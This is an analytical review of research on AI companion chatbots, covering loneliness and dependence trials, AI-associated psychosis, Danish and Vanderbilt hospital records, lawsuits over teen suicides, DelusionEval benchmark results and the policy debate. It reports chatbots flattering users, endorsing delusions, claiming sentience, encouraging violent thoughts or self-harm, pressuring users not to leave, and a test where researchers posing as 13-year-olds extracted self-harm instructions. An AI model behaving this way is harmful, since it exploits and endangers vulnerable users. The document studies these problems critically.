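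How people talked to ChatGPT and what they talked about were therefore assigned at random, but participants chose how long to talk. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with individual averages ranging from one minute to nearly 28. Those who talked for longer ended up lonelier and had less contact with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels. They also scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. The table shows the differences associated with one standard deviation of extra daily use.

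| Outcome | Difference in points | Difference relative to the initial spread of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (scale of 1 to 4) | +0.034 | 0.04 standard deviations |
| Contact with people (scale of 0 to 5) | −0.054 | 0.06 |
| Emotional dependence (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.106 | 0.15 |
| Problematic use | +0.040 | 0.11 |

The differences are small, and they are associations rather than proven effects, because people chose how much to talk. An invented example shows how heavy users could be lonelier even if the chatbot did no harm. Suppose 100 people take part in a study and the chatbot affects none of them. Forty are lonely and score 3 on the loneliness scale, and the other 60 score 2. Lonely people have more reason to chat, so three quarters of them use the chatbot heavily, compared with a quarter of the others.

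| | Heavy users | Light users |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely people (score 3) | 30 | 10 |
| Other people (score 2) | 15 | 45 |
| Average loneliness | 2.67 | 2.18 |

The heavy users are about half a point lonelier, yet the chatbot did nothing to anyone.

Adjusting for loneliness at the start, as Fang and colleagues did, would remove this gap but not one that opens up during the study. Suppose that ten of the 60 people who started at 2 fall out with a friend in the second week and rise to 3. If seven of those ten are among the 15 heavy users, the heavy users in this group now average 2.47 and the light users 2.07, even though they all started at the same score and the chatbot had no effect. The link in the real study was less than a tenth the size of this difference, so a few such cases would be enough to produce it.

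The trial offers some evidence that this is what happened. When Fang and colleagues adjusted for dozens of other characteristics, including personality, attachment and trust in AI, the link between time spent and loneliness shrank to 0.01 and was no longer statistically significant. Time spent was still linked to dependence, problematic use and less social contact. This isn't conclusive, because the team measured some of those characteristics, including trust, at the end of the study. If long conversations increase trust and trust increases loneliness, adjusting for trust would hide a real effect.

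People randomly assigned to the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day on average, compared with 4.4 minutes for people assigned to type. If the extra time caused loneliness, the engaging voice should have made people slightly lonelier, unless something else about it offset the effect. The people who used it don't appear to have been lonelier than those who typed, but a difference of less than two minutes a day is a weak test.

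Fang and colleagues also report that voice users were less lonely than text users, and that people assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own. These comparisons are randomised, so they should be the most reliable results in the paper, but their statistics appear to contain a mistake. The regression table lists 981 observations, but its other figures fit 4,905, or five per person. Counting each person five times makes the margins of error too small by a factor of about 2.2. With corrected margins, neither difference in loneliness would be statistically significant, although the link with time spent would be. The paper's other main model, which handles repeated measurements properly, also shows no significant effect of voice or topic on loneliness.

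Across the whole trial, loneliness fell by about 0.02 points a week, and contact with other people also fell. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so either change could be due to the time of year, as the researchers acknowledge.

### What happens over a year

Most people in these trials were not regular companion users, and a month is short compared with a relationship that lasts for years. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom shared their chat records. About 12% of those surveyed said they used it mainly for companionship. Their wellbeing was roughly half a standard deviation lower than other users', a much larger difference than any in the trials. The gap was wider among people who used the chatbots intensively or confided in them a lot.

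More intensive use in general was associated with *higher* wellbeing, so the amount of use cannot be the whole explanation. The reason for use seems to matter more. Users with fewer close friends and relatives were also more likely to use chatbots for companionship, which suggests that their circumstances came first.

Stanford's publicity went further than the study did. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) is about loneliness getting worse, which a survey at one point in time cannot show. Loneliness was also only one of six components of the wellbeing score, which also included life satisfaction and a sense of belonging. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that using chatbots for companionship changed the link between a small social circle and low wellbeing. Stanford University (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Diyi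 Yang, as saying that "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI", which may be true but which the survey does not establish.

For *Living with AI Companions*, the same team surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and heard back from 439 about a year later. How people used chatbots at the start had no significant direct link with their wellbeing a year later. The paper's claim that companionship "predicts" lower wellbeing rests on an indirect link. People who were heavily engaged at the start tended to be heavily engaged a year later, and heavy engagement at that point went with lower wellbeing. This indirect link was tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations.

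People who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey also spent less time with others in person (coefficients of −0.14 to −0.17), and this accounted for much of their lower wellbeing. The researchers suggest that chatbots displace human company, but the figures for chatbot use, time with other people and wellbeing all come from the second survey, so any event that left a user alone and unhappy would look the same as displacement.

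The best attempt so far to work out the order of events is by Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* They surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Unlike the Stanford team, they did not limit themselves to users of one companion app. What they found depends on how they measured loneliness:

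- With a single question about emotional isolation, an increase in social chatbot use predicted an increase in loneliness.
- With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

Perhaps lonely people turn to chatbots, which then make them a little lonelier. Dunn takes this view in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, where she says that turning to AI can "potentially exacerbate feelings of loneliness". Or the single question may mostly pick up passing moods, which would rise and fall with chatbot use during a bad few months. Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory and urge caution. Their study is still better evidence for the safety report's word "increased" than anything the report cites, because it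 tracks changes in the same people. It came out too late for the report to use.

### Why the studies disagree

The experiments conflict less than their titles suggest, since they compared chatbots with different things over different periods.

| Alternative to the chatbot | Length | Loneliness of the chatbot group in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, a journal or a task-based assistant | One session | Lower |
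| Chatting with a human stranger | One session | About the same |
| Writing one sentence a day in a journal | Two weeks | About the same |
| Texting another student | Two weeks | Higher |
| Word games | Three weeks | About the same |
| A colder chatbot | Four weeks | About the same |

The results depend on what the chatbot is compared with. Over two weeks, a chatbot does badly compared with a person, but the chatbot group did not get lonelier. Chatbots do better when compared with no intervention. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a six-week study in which students with a wellness-oriented companion had better emotional and general wellbeing than students without the app. Some of that difference could come from expecting a wellness app to help, since students without the app had no such expectation.

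But the comparison cannot explain everything, because journals and strangers each appear twice in the table, with different results. In one session, the companion beat a journal and matched a stranger. Over two weeks, it only matched a journal and did worse than a stranger. The participants and chatbots also differed, but duration is the simplest explanation. A stranger who texts every day for two weeks is becoming an acquaintance and may suggest meeting in person. With a chatbot, the appeal of the first conversation wears off, as it did in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

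The relief may fade because people come to feel less heard. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes the relief as temporary and strongest when users feel heard. In the month-long trial, people felt a little less understood by their chatbot every week. Epley, a researcher whom Fortune (2026) interviewed about data on chatbot conversations, argues that chatbots do not provide "that sense of being known by another person". If relief depends on feeling heard, and that feeling weakens with time, hour-long and month-long studies should give different answers.

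The effect of the amount of use is harder to judge because the trials hardly varied it. Participants in all of the longer trials talked for roughly five to ten minutes a day, whereas the worry in Box 2.6 is about heavy use. Even the heaviest user in the trial by Fang and colleagues averaged less than half an hour a day. The trials therefore don't show whether spending four hours every night with a companion is safe or harmful.

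There is little evidence for the common assumption that companions help lonely people least and harm them most. Guingrich and Graziano divided their Replika users into a more vulnerable group of 31 and a less vulnerable group of 47, based on loneliness, mental health, self-esteem and similar measures. The vulnerable group did not report larger effects on their social lives, but with so few people, the study could have detected only a large difference. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* cites research in which structured mental health programmes with an AI companion helped lonelier users more. Prior loneliness explains who uses companions much better than it explains why the studies disagree.

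Chatbot design explains little of the disagreement so far, since how friendly the chatbot was made no measurable difference to social or emotional health in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. A chatbot built for a specific purpose, such as coaching people to contact their friends, could still have an effect.

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from treating loneliness and social contact as one outcome. A person who talks to a companion instead of going out may feel less lonely but see fewer people. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, average loneliness and average social contact both fell. Research in *Psychology & Marketing* points to a similar trade-off. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) reports that companions that imitate emotional intelligence can improve a user's mental health but may weaken their relationships with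 other people. The loss of contact could matter more to the safety report's concern about autonomy than the change in loneliness.

### Does daily use create dependence?

Emotional dependence stayed low during the trial by Fang and colleagues and showed no significant weekly trend. The link between time spent and dependence was the strongest of the four links, but people who crave a chatbot will use it more, which could explain some of it. People who had used companion chatbots before the trial were also more dependent on ChatGPT at the end, even when the analysis adjusted for their early dependence scores.

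Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week trial with a more useful comparison group. In it, Chandra and colleagues asked 89 people to have social and emotional conversations with a general-purpose chatbot every day, and another 60 to use AI and the internet as they normally would. The first group became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it. They also said they liked spending time with other people, and liked it more as the weeks passed.

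Box 2.6 cites Guingrich and Graziano's trial as evidence that some studies found no measurable effect on dependence. That description is generous, because they did not use a dependence questionnaire. They asked participants four weeks after the trial whether they had continued. Of the 65 Replika users who answered, 14 had, compared with 40 of the 65 people who had played word games. The result shows that most people who are paid to try a companion don't get hooked on it. But Wordle is habit-forming, and a person can play it every day without any emotional need for it.

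Kirk and colleagues found the clearest sign of a risk. They sorted participants into four groups by whether they came to like the chatbot more or less, and whether they became more or less sad when conversations ended. About 23% liked it less but became sadder when conversations ended, which the researchers call a signal of dependency formation. This figure is not a rate of dependence, because random changes in people's ratings would have put about a quarter of them in each group.

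The comparison between the friendly and cold chatbots is more informative, because people were randomly assigned to one or the other. For every 23 people who had a friendly chatbot instead of a cold one, one extra person showed the pattern. When the friendly chatbot also discussed personal matters, as a companion would, it was one extra person for every 11. People with friendly chatbots also became more interested in having an AI companion in future, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. A single session had no such effect a month later.

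This suggests that companion-like design can start some people on a path towards dependence within a month, even when their wellbeing has not changed. The trial ended there, so we don't know whether they go on to become dependent. None of these trials specifically recruited people who already spend hours a day with a companion. Assigning people to start such heavy use would be hard to justify, but researchers could recruit existing heavy users and randomly assign half of them to cut down for a month. If that half became less lonely and craved the companion less, it would be good evidence that heavy use had been part of the cause.

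## Can chatbot use worsen mental illness?

Chatbot use probably makes delusions worse in some people who already have them or are starting to develop them. It is much less clear whether chatbot use can make a healthy person psychotic, and nobody knows how often either happens. Bengio and colleagues write that systematic studies are lacking and that there is "no clear evidence" that chatbot use causes any particular mental health problem.

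The International AI Safety Report 2026 still identifies cause for concern. Some research suggests that chatbots amplify delusional thinking in vulnerable people, and other research suggests that vulnerable people use AI more. If both are true, the effects multiply. In a hypothetical case, if an hour of chatting is three times as risky for one person as for another, and that person chats for twice as many hours, their total risk is six times as high.

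### How a chatbot could strengthen a delusion

A delusion is a belief that stays fixed despite evidence against it. It is one symptom of psychosis, which can also involve hallucinations and disorganised thinking. The popular term "AI psychosis" is not a recognised diagnosis. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses "AI-associated psychosis" instead, because researchers have observed an association but have not established causation.

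The best-known explanation is a feedback loop, which Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, call "bidirectional belief amplification". Their example starts with someone whose team went to lunch without them:

1. The person asks the chatbot whether their colleagues left them out on purpose.
2. The chatbot tends to agree, because training on people's ratings rewards sycophancy. Its answer sounds confident whether or not there is any evidence.
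3. The person takes the answer as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider. Most people give extra weight to information that fits their beliefs, and people with psychosis tend to reach firm conclusions from little evidence.
4. The person replies with more certainty. The model writes each reply on the basis of the whole conversation, which now contains a stronger suspicion, so its next reply may go further.
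5. The person trusts the chatbot more and talks to other people less, and so loses contact with those who might have questioned the belief.

Dohnány and colleagues tested part of this loop in 300 simulated conversations. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia, another played the chatbot, and a third rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. Each side's paranoia predicted how paranoid the other side's next message would be, after accounting for how paranoid the other side already was. The coefficient was 0.45 from user to chatbot and 0.37 from chatbot to user.

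The simulation shows that two language models can intensify each other's responses, but not that people would respond in the same way. The researchers also told the chatbot which personality to adopt, and some of these personalities encouraged paranoia. Two of the researchers report similar patterns among their own clinic patients, which is suggestive but anecdotal.

*Folie à deux* is an old psychiatric term for a delusion that one person passes to another. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that applying the term to chatbots attributes an illness to a machine. This is a fair criticism of the name, but the feedback loop between user and chatbot would work just as well if the chatbot believed nothing. Dohnány and colleagues do not strongly claim that it believes anything.

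Carlbring and Andersson (2025) make a more substantial objection in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*. People with psychosis have long worked books, films, music and new technology into their delusions, and chatbots may just be the latest material. That could well explain cases in which someone has a delusion *about* AI. It is a weaker explanation for cases in which the chatbot endorses the delusion, because books and films can't respond to what a person says. Carlbring and Andersson also accept that sycophancy may reinforce psychotic thinking.

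### What cases and chat logs can show

The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. Reports of such cases followed, mostly in the news. In *Delusions by design?*, Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) reviewed about 15 of them and found three recurring themes: a spiritual or messianic revelation, a belief that the AI was sentient or godlike, and a romantic attachment to it. Many of the people involved had started by using the chatbot for practical tasks.

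Morrin and colleagues conclude that chatbots reinforce delusions rather than cause schizophrenia in people who were well. This is plausible, but the reported cases are weak evidence for it because, as *Rethinking AI Psychosis* points out, nobody knows what most of the people in them were suffering from.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026), a clinical case report, describes a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. A chatbot had appeared to support his delusions and had contradicted medical advice. As the title indicates, the doctors attributed the episode to a substance, so the chatbot may have made an existing crisis worse.

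A case like this can establish what the chatbot wrote and suggest how it might have done harm, but it can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. A person entering a manic episode often sleeps little and talks a lot, so a week of all-night chatting could as easily be an early symptom as a cause.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. The researchers obtained the complete chat logs, totalling 391,562 messages, of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm by their own or their family's account. Many of the logs came through a support group. The researchers used a language model to label the messages for 28 kinds of behaviour and checked a sample of 560 by hand.

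About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way, and in 21.2% the chatbots presented themselves as sentient. Romantic messages and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations. When users mentioned violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases. When users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots usually acknowledged their feelings, but in a small number of cases encouraged self-harm.

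These logs strongly suggest that the chatbots played an active part in the users' delusions. They can't show how common such conversations are, because the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion. The study also had no comparison group, and chatbots flatter many people who never become deluded, so the sycophancy figure is less striking than it looks.

### What hospital records add

Studying psychiatric records avoids relying on cases that journalists chose to report. Aarhus University's *New research* describes how Østergaard's team searched the records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". They found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed their mental health. The most common problem was delusions, in 11 patients. Others included suicidal thoughts or self-harm, eating disorders and mania. The team also found 32 patients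 who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or for company.

Østergaard calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg" because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. Many cases probably did go unrecorded, but so did many helpful or harmless uses. Mentions of harmful use increased over time, which he attributes partly to greater awareness among staff. He acknowledges that the study does not prove causation, but considers the evidence strong enough to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

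A larger American study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, October 2026), searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. It found 73 patients with a psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI. In 28 of these cases, chatbot use had apparently made the psychosis worse. Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used AI harmlessly, for instance to find recipes.

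First psychotic episodes were more common in the first group, affecting 17 of its 28 patients, compared with three of the 17 harmless users and eight of the patients with delusions about AI. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness, which is plausible because a belief that is still forming should be easier to strengthen. But doctors meeting a patient for the first time may also ask more about recent habits, and so record more chatbot use.

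Bergson and colleagues also judged what part the chatbot played. It amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases and became the subject of the delusion in six. It seemed to set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. This fits the conclusion of Morrin and colleagues and rests on better evidence, although the categories have not yet been clinically validated and the raters relied on brief notes.

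The 28 patients make up 0.013% of everyone receiving mental health care at the centre, or about one in 7,700. Bergson and colleagues write that this "converges" with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but the two figures measure different things. OpenAI's covers people who seem unwell for any reason in a given week, while the Vanderbilt figure covers patients whose doctors recorded a harmful effect of AI at some point in more than three years. The Danish study is a better comparison. Its 11 patients with delusions were about 0.02% of the total, the same order of magnitude, though both studies depend on what staff happened to write down.

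### Does distress come before heavy use?

Bengio and colleagues' claim that vulnerable people use AI more rests on Huang and colleagues' study of 3,843 adolescents, the one in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI but not the other way round. In simplified form, the method estimates two equations together, with "distress" standing for anxiety and depression:

later dependence = a × earlier dependence + b × earlier distress

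later distress = c × earlier distress + d × earlier dependence

The terms a and c account for how little people tend to change. If distress leads to dependence, b should be positive, and if dependence leads to distress, d should be positive. Huang and colleagues found the first pattern but not the second.

The study supports the report's wording only indirectly, because it measured dependence rather than the amount of use. It also has no bearing on psychosis. And an average over thousands of teenagers can stay the same even if a chatbot seriously harms a few of them.

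### Deaths and lawsuits

Bengio and colleagues refer to media reports of "isolated cases" of psychosis or suicide in the context of chatbot use. The two best-known deaths are those of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who used Character.AI, and Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who used ChatGPT. In November 2025 two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, with allegations that included dependency, delusions and suicide.

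More lawsuits have followed. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). A California man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). In October Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, filed three more suits, including one concerning Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon.

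The Habib case is one of 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (1 December 2026) presents it as an open question whether the law can hold the company responsible.

The teenagers' deaths and their use of chatbots are documented. Moore and colleagues also found that chatbots sometimes encouraged self-harm in the chat logs they studied. The courts still have to decide whether, as the families allege, the conversations contributed to a particular death and the company was at fault. This is difficult to judge from outside, because suicide usually has several causes and each side in a lawsuit selects the messages that help its case. A verdict against OpenAI would not show how often chatbots do harm.

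### Chatbots built for mental health care

Many people find chatbots helpful when they are struggling. Diel and colleagues cite surveys in which 24% to 48.7% of users had turned to language models for their mental health. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* describes a survey of more than 1,200 American psychologists, 35% of whom had patients who used AI as an additional therapist. Most worried about possible harm, but for someone on a long waiting list, the alternative may be no help.

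The best evidence of benefit is for chatbots designed for treatment. Bengio and colleagues report "small-to-moderate improvements" in managing depression, and mention round-the-clock availability as a particular advantage. By convention, a small effect is about 0.2 standard deviations and a moderate one about 0.5. If symptoms follow a bell curve, the average person with the chatbot would then be doing better than 58% to 69% of people without it.

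Chatbots based on language models have shown promise too. Moore and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which a generative chatbot significantly reduced symptoms among American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders, compared with a waiting list. Some of the benefit may come from people's expectations, as in the six-week study of a wellness companion. In other research they cite, people struggled to tell chatbots' replies from therapists' and rated the chatbots' as more empathetic. Østergaard is unconvinced by the trials so far and wants chatbots tested as rigorously as other treatments.

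None of this evidence can vouch for AI companions, for several reasons:

- **The products differ.** Many therapy chatbots follow a decision tree with rules that their makers set in advance, as *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* explains. Such a program can't improvise its way into endorsing a delusion. A companion writes every reply afresh, and its maker may have tuned it for engagement.
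- **The conditions differ.** According to Diel and colleagues, the chatbots in existing reviews typically had clinical oversight or safeguards specific to mental health. Most of the reported harm occurred when people used general-purpose chatbots alone, for as long as they liked.
- **The users and outcomes differ.** The benefits that Bengio and colleagues describe are for low-risk use, such as managing symptoms. A fall in depression scores does not show that a chatbot is safe for someone who is becoming psychotic.

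Trials are also too small to rule out rare harm. If none of the n people in a trial suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. For a trial of 200 people, that is 1.5%, which would be 15,000 people among a million users.

### How general chatbots respond to people in crisis

Bengio and colleagues cite tests in which general and specialist chatbots answered prompts about suicide inconsistently. In one evaluation, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini reliably refused the most dangerous questions and answered the least dangerous ones, but differed on those in between. Another study found that general chatbots expressed stigma towards people with mental health conditions and responded inappropriately in common therapy situations.

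Most tests of this kind use a single message or a short invented conversation, but real crises tend to develop more slowly. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper by clinicians, describes a minority of users who drift into delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, seldom with a single tipping point. A model could pass every short test and still go along with a user's delusions or suicidal thinking after weeks of use.

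*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested newer models on real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. It used 589 excerpts of up to about 20 messages each. For each user message, the model being tested received the original conversation up to that point and wrote its own reply. Another model then checked the reply for 16 behaviours. The table shows the percentage of replies with each kind of behaviour.

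| Behaviour | Original chatbots | GPT-4o, tested again | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging delusions | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Expressing a personal bond, such as romantic love | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Sycophancy | 62.2% | 35.5% | About 21% |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | Under 1% |

GPT-5.4 looks much better than the original chatbots partly because of how the researchers chose the conversations. They picked stretches in which the chatbot had behaved badly, and any model will probably do better on a second attempt at its worst moments. GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, encouraged delusions far less often the second time. The last two columns give a fairer comparison, and GPT-5.4 still encouraged delusions less than a third as often there. It also discouraged users from self-harm or violence in 63.2% of replies, compared with 25% for the original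 chatbots.

Other models improved much less. With its reasoning mode off, Grok 4.20 facilitated harm in 11.6% of replies, almost exactly the original rate. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed a personal bond in 27% of replies, twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Qwen3.5-9B was the least sycophantic model in the test, yet it discouraged harm in only 5% of replies.

The exact percentages are uncertain because the automatic scoring agreed with human judgement only about 78% of the time. The test may also be too harsh on the new models, which had to continue conversations in which an older chatbot had already endorsed the delusion. Someone who had talked to GPT-5.4 from the start might never have reached that point.

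Chatbots still did worse in longer conversations. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages, the rate at which chatbots failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. People in the earlier chat-log study had much longer histories, averaging more than 20,000 messages each.

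## Why were policymakers urged to take this seriously?

The claim that politicians need to take emotional bonds with chatbots seriously comes from a Politico article. The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations. Bengio did voice concern about companions in interviews, and most of his reasons justify paying attention to the issue, but they are weaker evidence that companions harm the typical user. He also argued against a law specifically for companions.

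### Who said what

Politico published Pieter Haeck's *AI chatbots are not your friends, experts warn* on 3 February 2026, the day the safety report came out. Haeck opens by saying that millions of people are forming emotional bonds with chatbots, "a problem that politicians need to take seriously, according to top scientists". Bengio is the only scientist he quotes, and he doesn't quote Bengio saying this. The closest Bengio comes is advising governments and the European Commission to build up their own AI expertise, but that advice concerned the whole range of risks, including cyberattacks and bioweapons.

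The reference to "millions" of bonds is also Haeck's wording. Bengio and colleagues count users of companion apps, many of whom use them for fun. Haeck is more careful later, noting that the evidence is mixed and quoting the cautious version of the loneliness finding. His readers therefore got a better account of that finding than readers of the report's executive summary did.

Bengio and colleagues state that the report "does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair", although Bengio has ultimate responsibility for it. They also endorse no particular regulatory approach, as Dan Milmo makes clear in his Guardian explainer, *‘Deepfakes spreading and more AI companions’* (2026). The Irish Examiner's reprint, *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*, calls the report a "state-of-play document".

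Bengio, who chairs the report, would probably agree that policymakers should take emotional dependence on AI companions seriously, since that is a mild demand. But a minister who cites the report as a call for action on companions is actually citing a journalist's summary of Bengio's opinions.

### The reasons Bengio gave

Bengio told Haeck that "even the ordinary chatbots can become companions" given the right context and enough interaction. This is the best supported of his points. Many members of the Reddit community r/MyBoyfriendIsAI have a relationship with ChatGPT, though companionship is a small part of what people use general-purpose chatbots for.

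Bengio also said that "the AI is trying to make us, in the immediate moment, feel good", which is not always in our interest. "Trying" is imprecise, because the behaviour comes from training that rewards replies people like, but the experiments on sycophancy showed that the conflict he describes is real. For most people, the momentary comfort seems to do little harm, at least over the four weeks of the British trial of friendly and cold chatbots.

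His comparison with social media gets only one sentence in Haeck's article, but *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026), a paper for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, explains the argument behind it. A platform first offers a good product at a loss to attract users. Once it has enough users, it turns to advertisers, who pay for attention and precise targeting, so the company has a reason to keep people online longer and collect more data about them. The product gets worse, but users stay because leaving would mean losing contact with their friends. Meta earned 99% of its $164.5 billion revenue in 2024 from advertising.

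OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would put advertising on the free version of ChatGPT. Goutbeek argues that attachment can keep people using a chatbot, much as friends keep them on a social network. OpenAI restored GPT-4o and Replika restored erotic role-play in response to users' grief, which suggests that users who are attached to a product are reluctant to leave it.

This is a plausible forecast, and Goutbeek is right that the incentive exists. He is less convincing when he claims that subscriptions broadly align a company's interests with its users' because every prompt uses computing power the company must pay for. Replika sells subscriptions, yet its companions often answer a goodbye with emotional pressure. A subscriber who stops caring about the companion cancels, so a company without advertisers also gains from attachment. Goutbeek also writes that the average Character.AI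 user's 93 minutes a day are nearly eight times the average ChatGPT session, but this comparison is faulty because it sets a whole day's use against a single session.

### Children, and a fast-growing market

Bengio told Haeck he could see that the effect of companions on children, "especially adolescents", was attracting a lot of attention in political circles. That is true, but attention isn't evidence of harm, and the report he chairs contains almost nothing about children and companions.

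In *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, Negreiro and Anaç (2026) call children especially vulnerable because they are still developing cognitively and emotionally. They point to cases in which companions exposed children to sexualised conversations or prompted them to harm themselves. Goutbeek describes a test in which researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds. Within two minutes, they could get ChatGPT to explain how to self-harm. The test shows that the safeguards could fail badly, but not how often they fail for real teenagers.

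The numbers on how many teenagers have such relationships are softer than they look. Goutbeek cites a survey in which up to 19% of American high school students reported that they *or a friend* had used AI as a romantic partner. One student with an AI boyfriend can produce several yeses. Suppose that 3% of students have done this, that each student knows about six friends, and that the cases are spread at random:

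share answering yes = 1 − 0.97⁷ ≈ 19%

So the survey is compatible with a true figure of about 3%, which would still be roughly one student in every class of thirty.

A less believable figure for adults is circulating among European policymakers. Colombo's *AI companions, the spread of chatbots with which we create emotional relationships*, an article about the Parliament's research in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, reports that 20% of European adults claim to have a romantic relationship with a chatbot. That would be around 70 million people across the EU, nearly half the article's own figure for monthly ChatGPT users there. Either the question was much broader than the summary suggests or many people did not answer it seriously.

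Bengio told the Guardian that the use of companions, and the attachment they generate, had "spread like wildfire" over the past year. That description fits general-purpose chatbots, since ChatGPT grew from 200 million to 700 million weekly users in about a year, but nobody has shown that it fits companion apps. Character.AI's reported monthly audience was the same in October 2026 as two years earlier, and no study has tracked how attachment has changed over time.

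Bengio made his strongest statement at a Common Sense Media summit in Copenhagen in 2026. According to CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI design*, he called it "a huge mistake" to turn AI systems into human-like entities and said that developers should build tools instead. He added that there is much we don't understand about the consequences for children and society. This goes well beyond the safety report, which takes no position on whether chatbots should seem human. His argument is precautionary, since he objects to the design partly because its consequences are unknown.

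### Critics of the alarm

Some researchers think the concern goes beyond the evidence. Carlbring and Andersson made that argument about psychosis, and Fabes objects to treating bonds with chatbots mainly as a hazard. Critics can also cite the null result in Guingrich and Graziano's Replika trial.

Goutbeek wants new rules, but he concedes much of this. He calls it misleading to treat all emotional use of AI as harmful and describes the evidence of harm as thin, consisting of case reports, correlations and short experiments. He also considers what time with a companion replaces, which varies by user and which both sides tend to overlook. An hour with a companion is worrying if it replaces an hour with friends or a therapist, but much less so if it replaces an hour of scrolling alone or waiting for treatment.

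Commentators on companions sometimes claim more than the studies found. The Bennett School (2025), a public policy school in Cambridge, wrote of growing evidence that emotionally expressive conversations with chatbots can increase loneliness, particularly when they become personal. The randomised trial by Fang and colleagues does not clearly support the claim about personal conversations.

The critics have good evidence about the typical user, but their case is weaker for the small number of people who come to serious harm. The trials that found no average effect were far too small to detect such harm, and the hospital records and chat logs suggest that it does happen. Policymakers can take the problem seriously because of that minority without believing that companions are making the public lonelier.

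### What it costs to act early, and to wait

Policymakers face what the International AI Safety Report calls an "evidence dilemma," because AI changes quickly while evidence about its effects is slow to arrive. If they act early, they may entrench measures that don't work or that do harm, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Bengio and colleagues attribute the dilemma to gaps in scientific understanding and to information that companies keep to themselves. They don't apply the term to companions, but it fits the difficulties they list in the section on autonomy well: limited access to data on how people use AI systems, and little long-term evidence.

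The main drawback of acting early is that people would lose support. The Bennett School cites an analysis of NHS data in which 16,522 people had been waiting more than 18 months for mental health treatment, compared with 2,059 waiting that long for planned physical care. Some of those people talk to a chatbot in the meantime. The loss might be modest for the average user, since daily chatting had little effect in the longer trials, but it could be enormous for the suicidal Replika user who called the app a "lifeline".

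Abrupt interventions can have unintended effects because regulators can't fully control how a company complies. Italy's 2023 order against Replika aimed to protect minors, but the company's response left adult users around the world mourning their companions.

Early rules can also delay the gathering of evidence. Goutbeek points out that a European study of how chatbots affect psychiatric patients would require classifying the chatbot as a medical device and getting it registered and approved. These patients can use the same chatbot at home without any of those steps.

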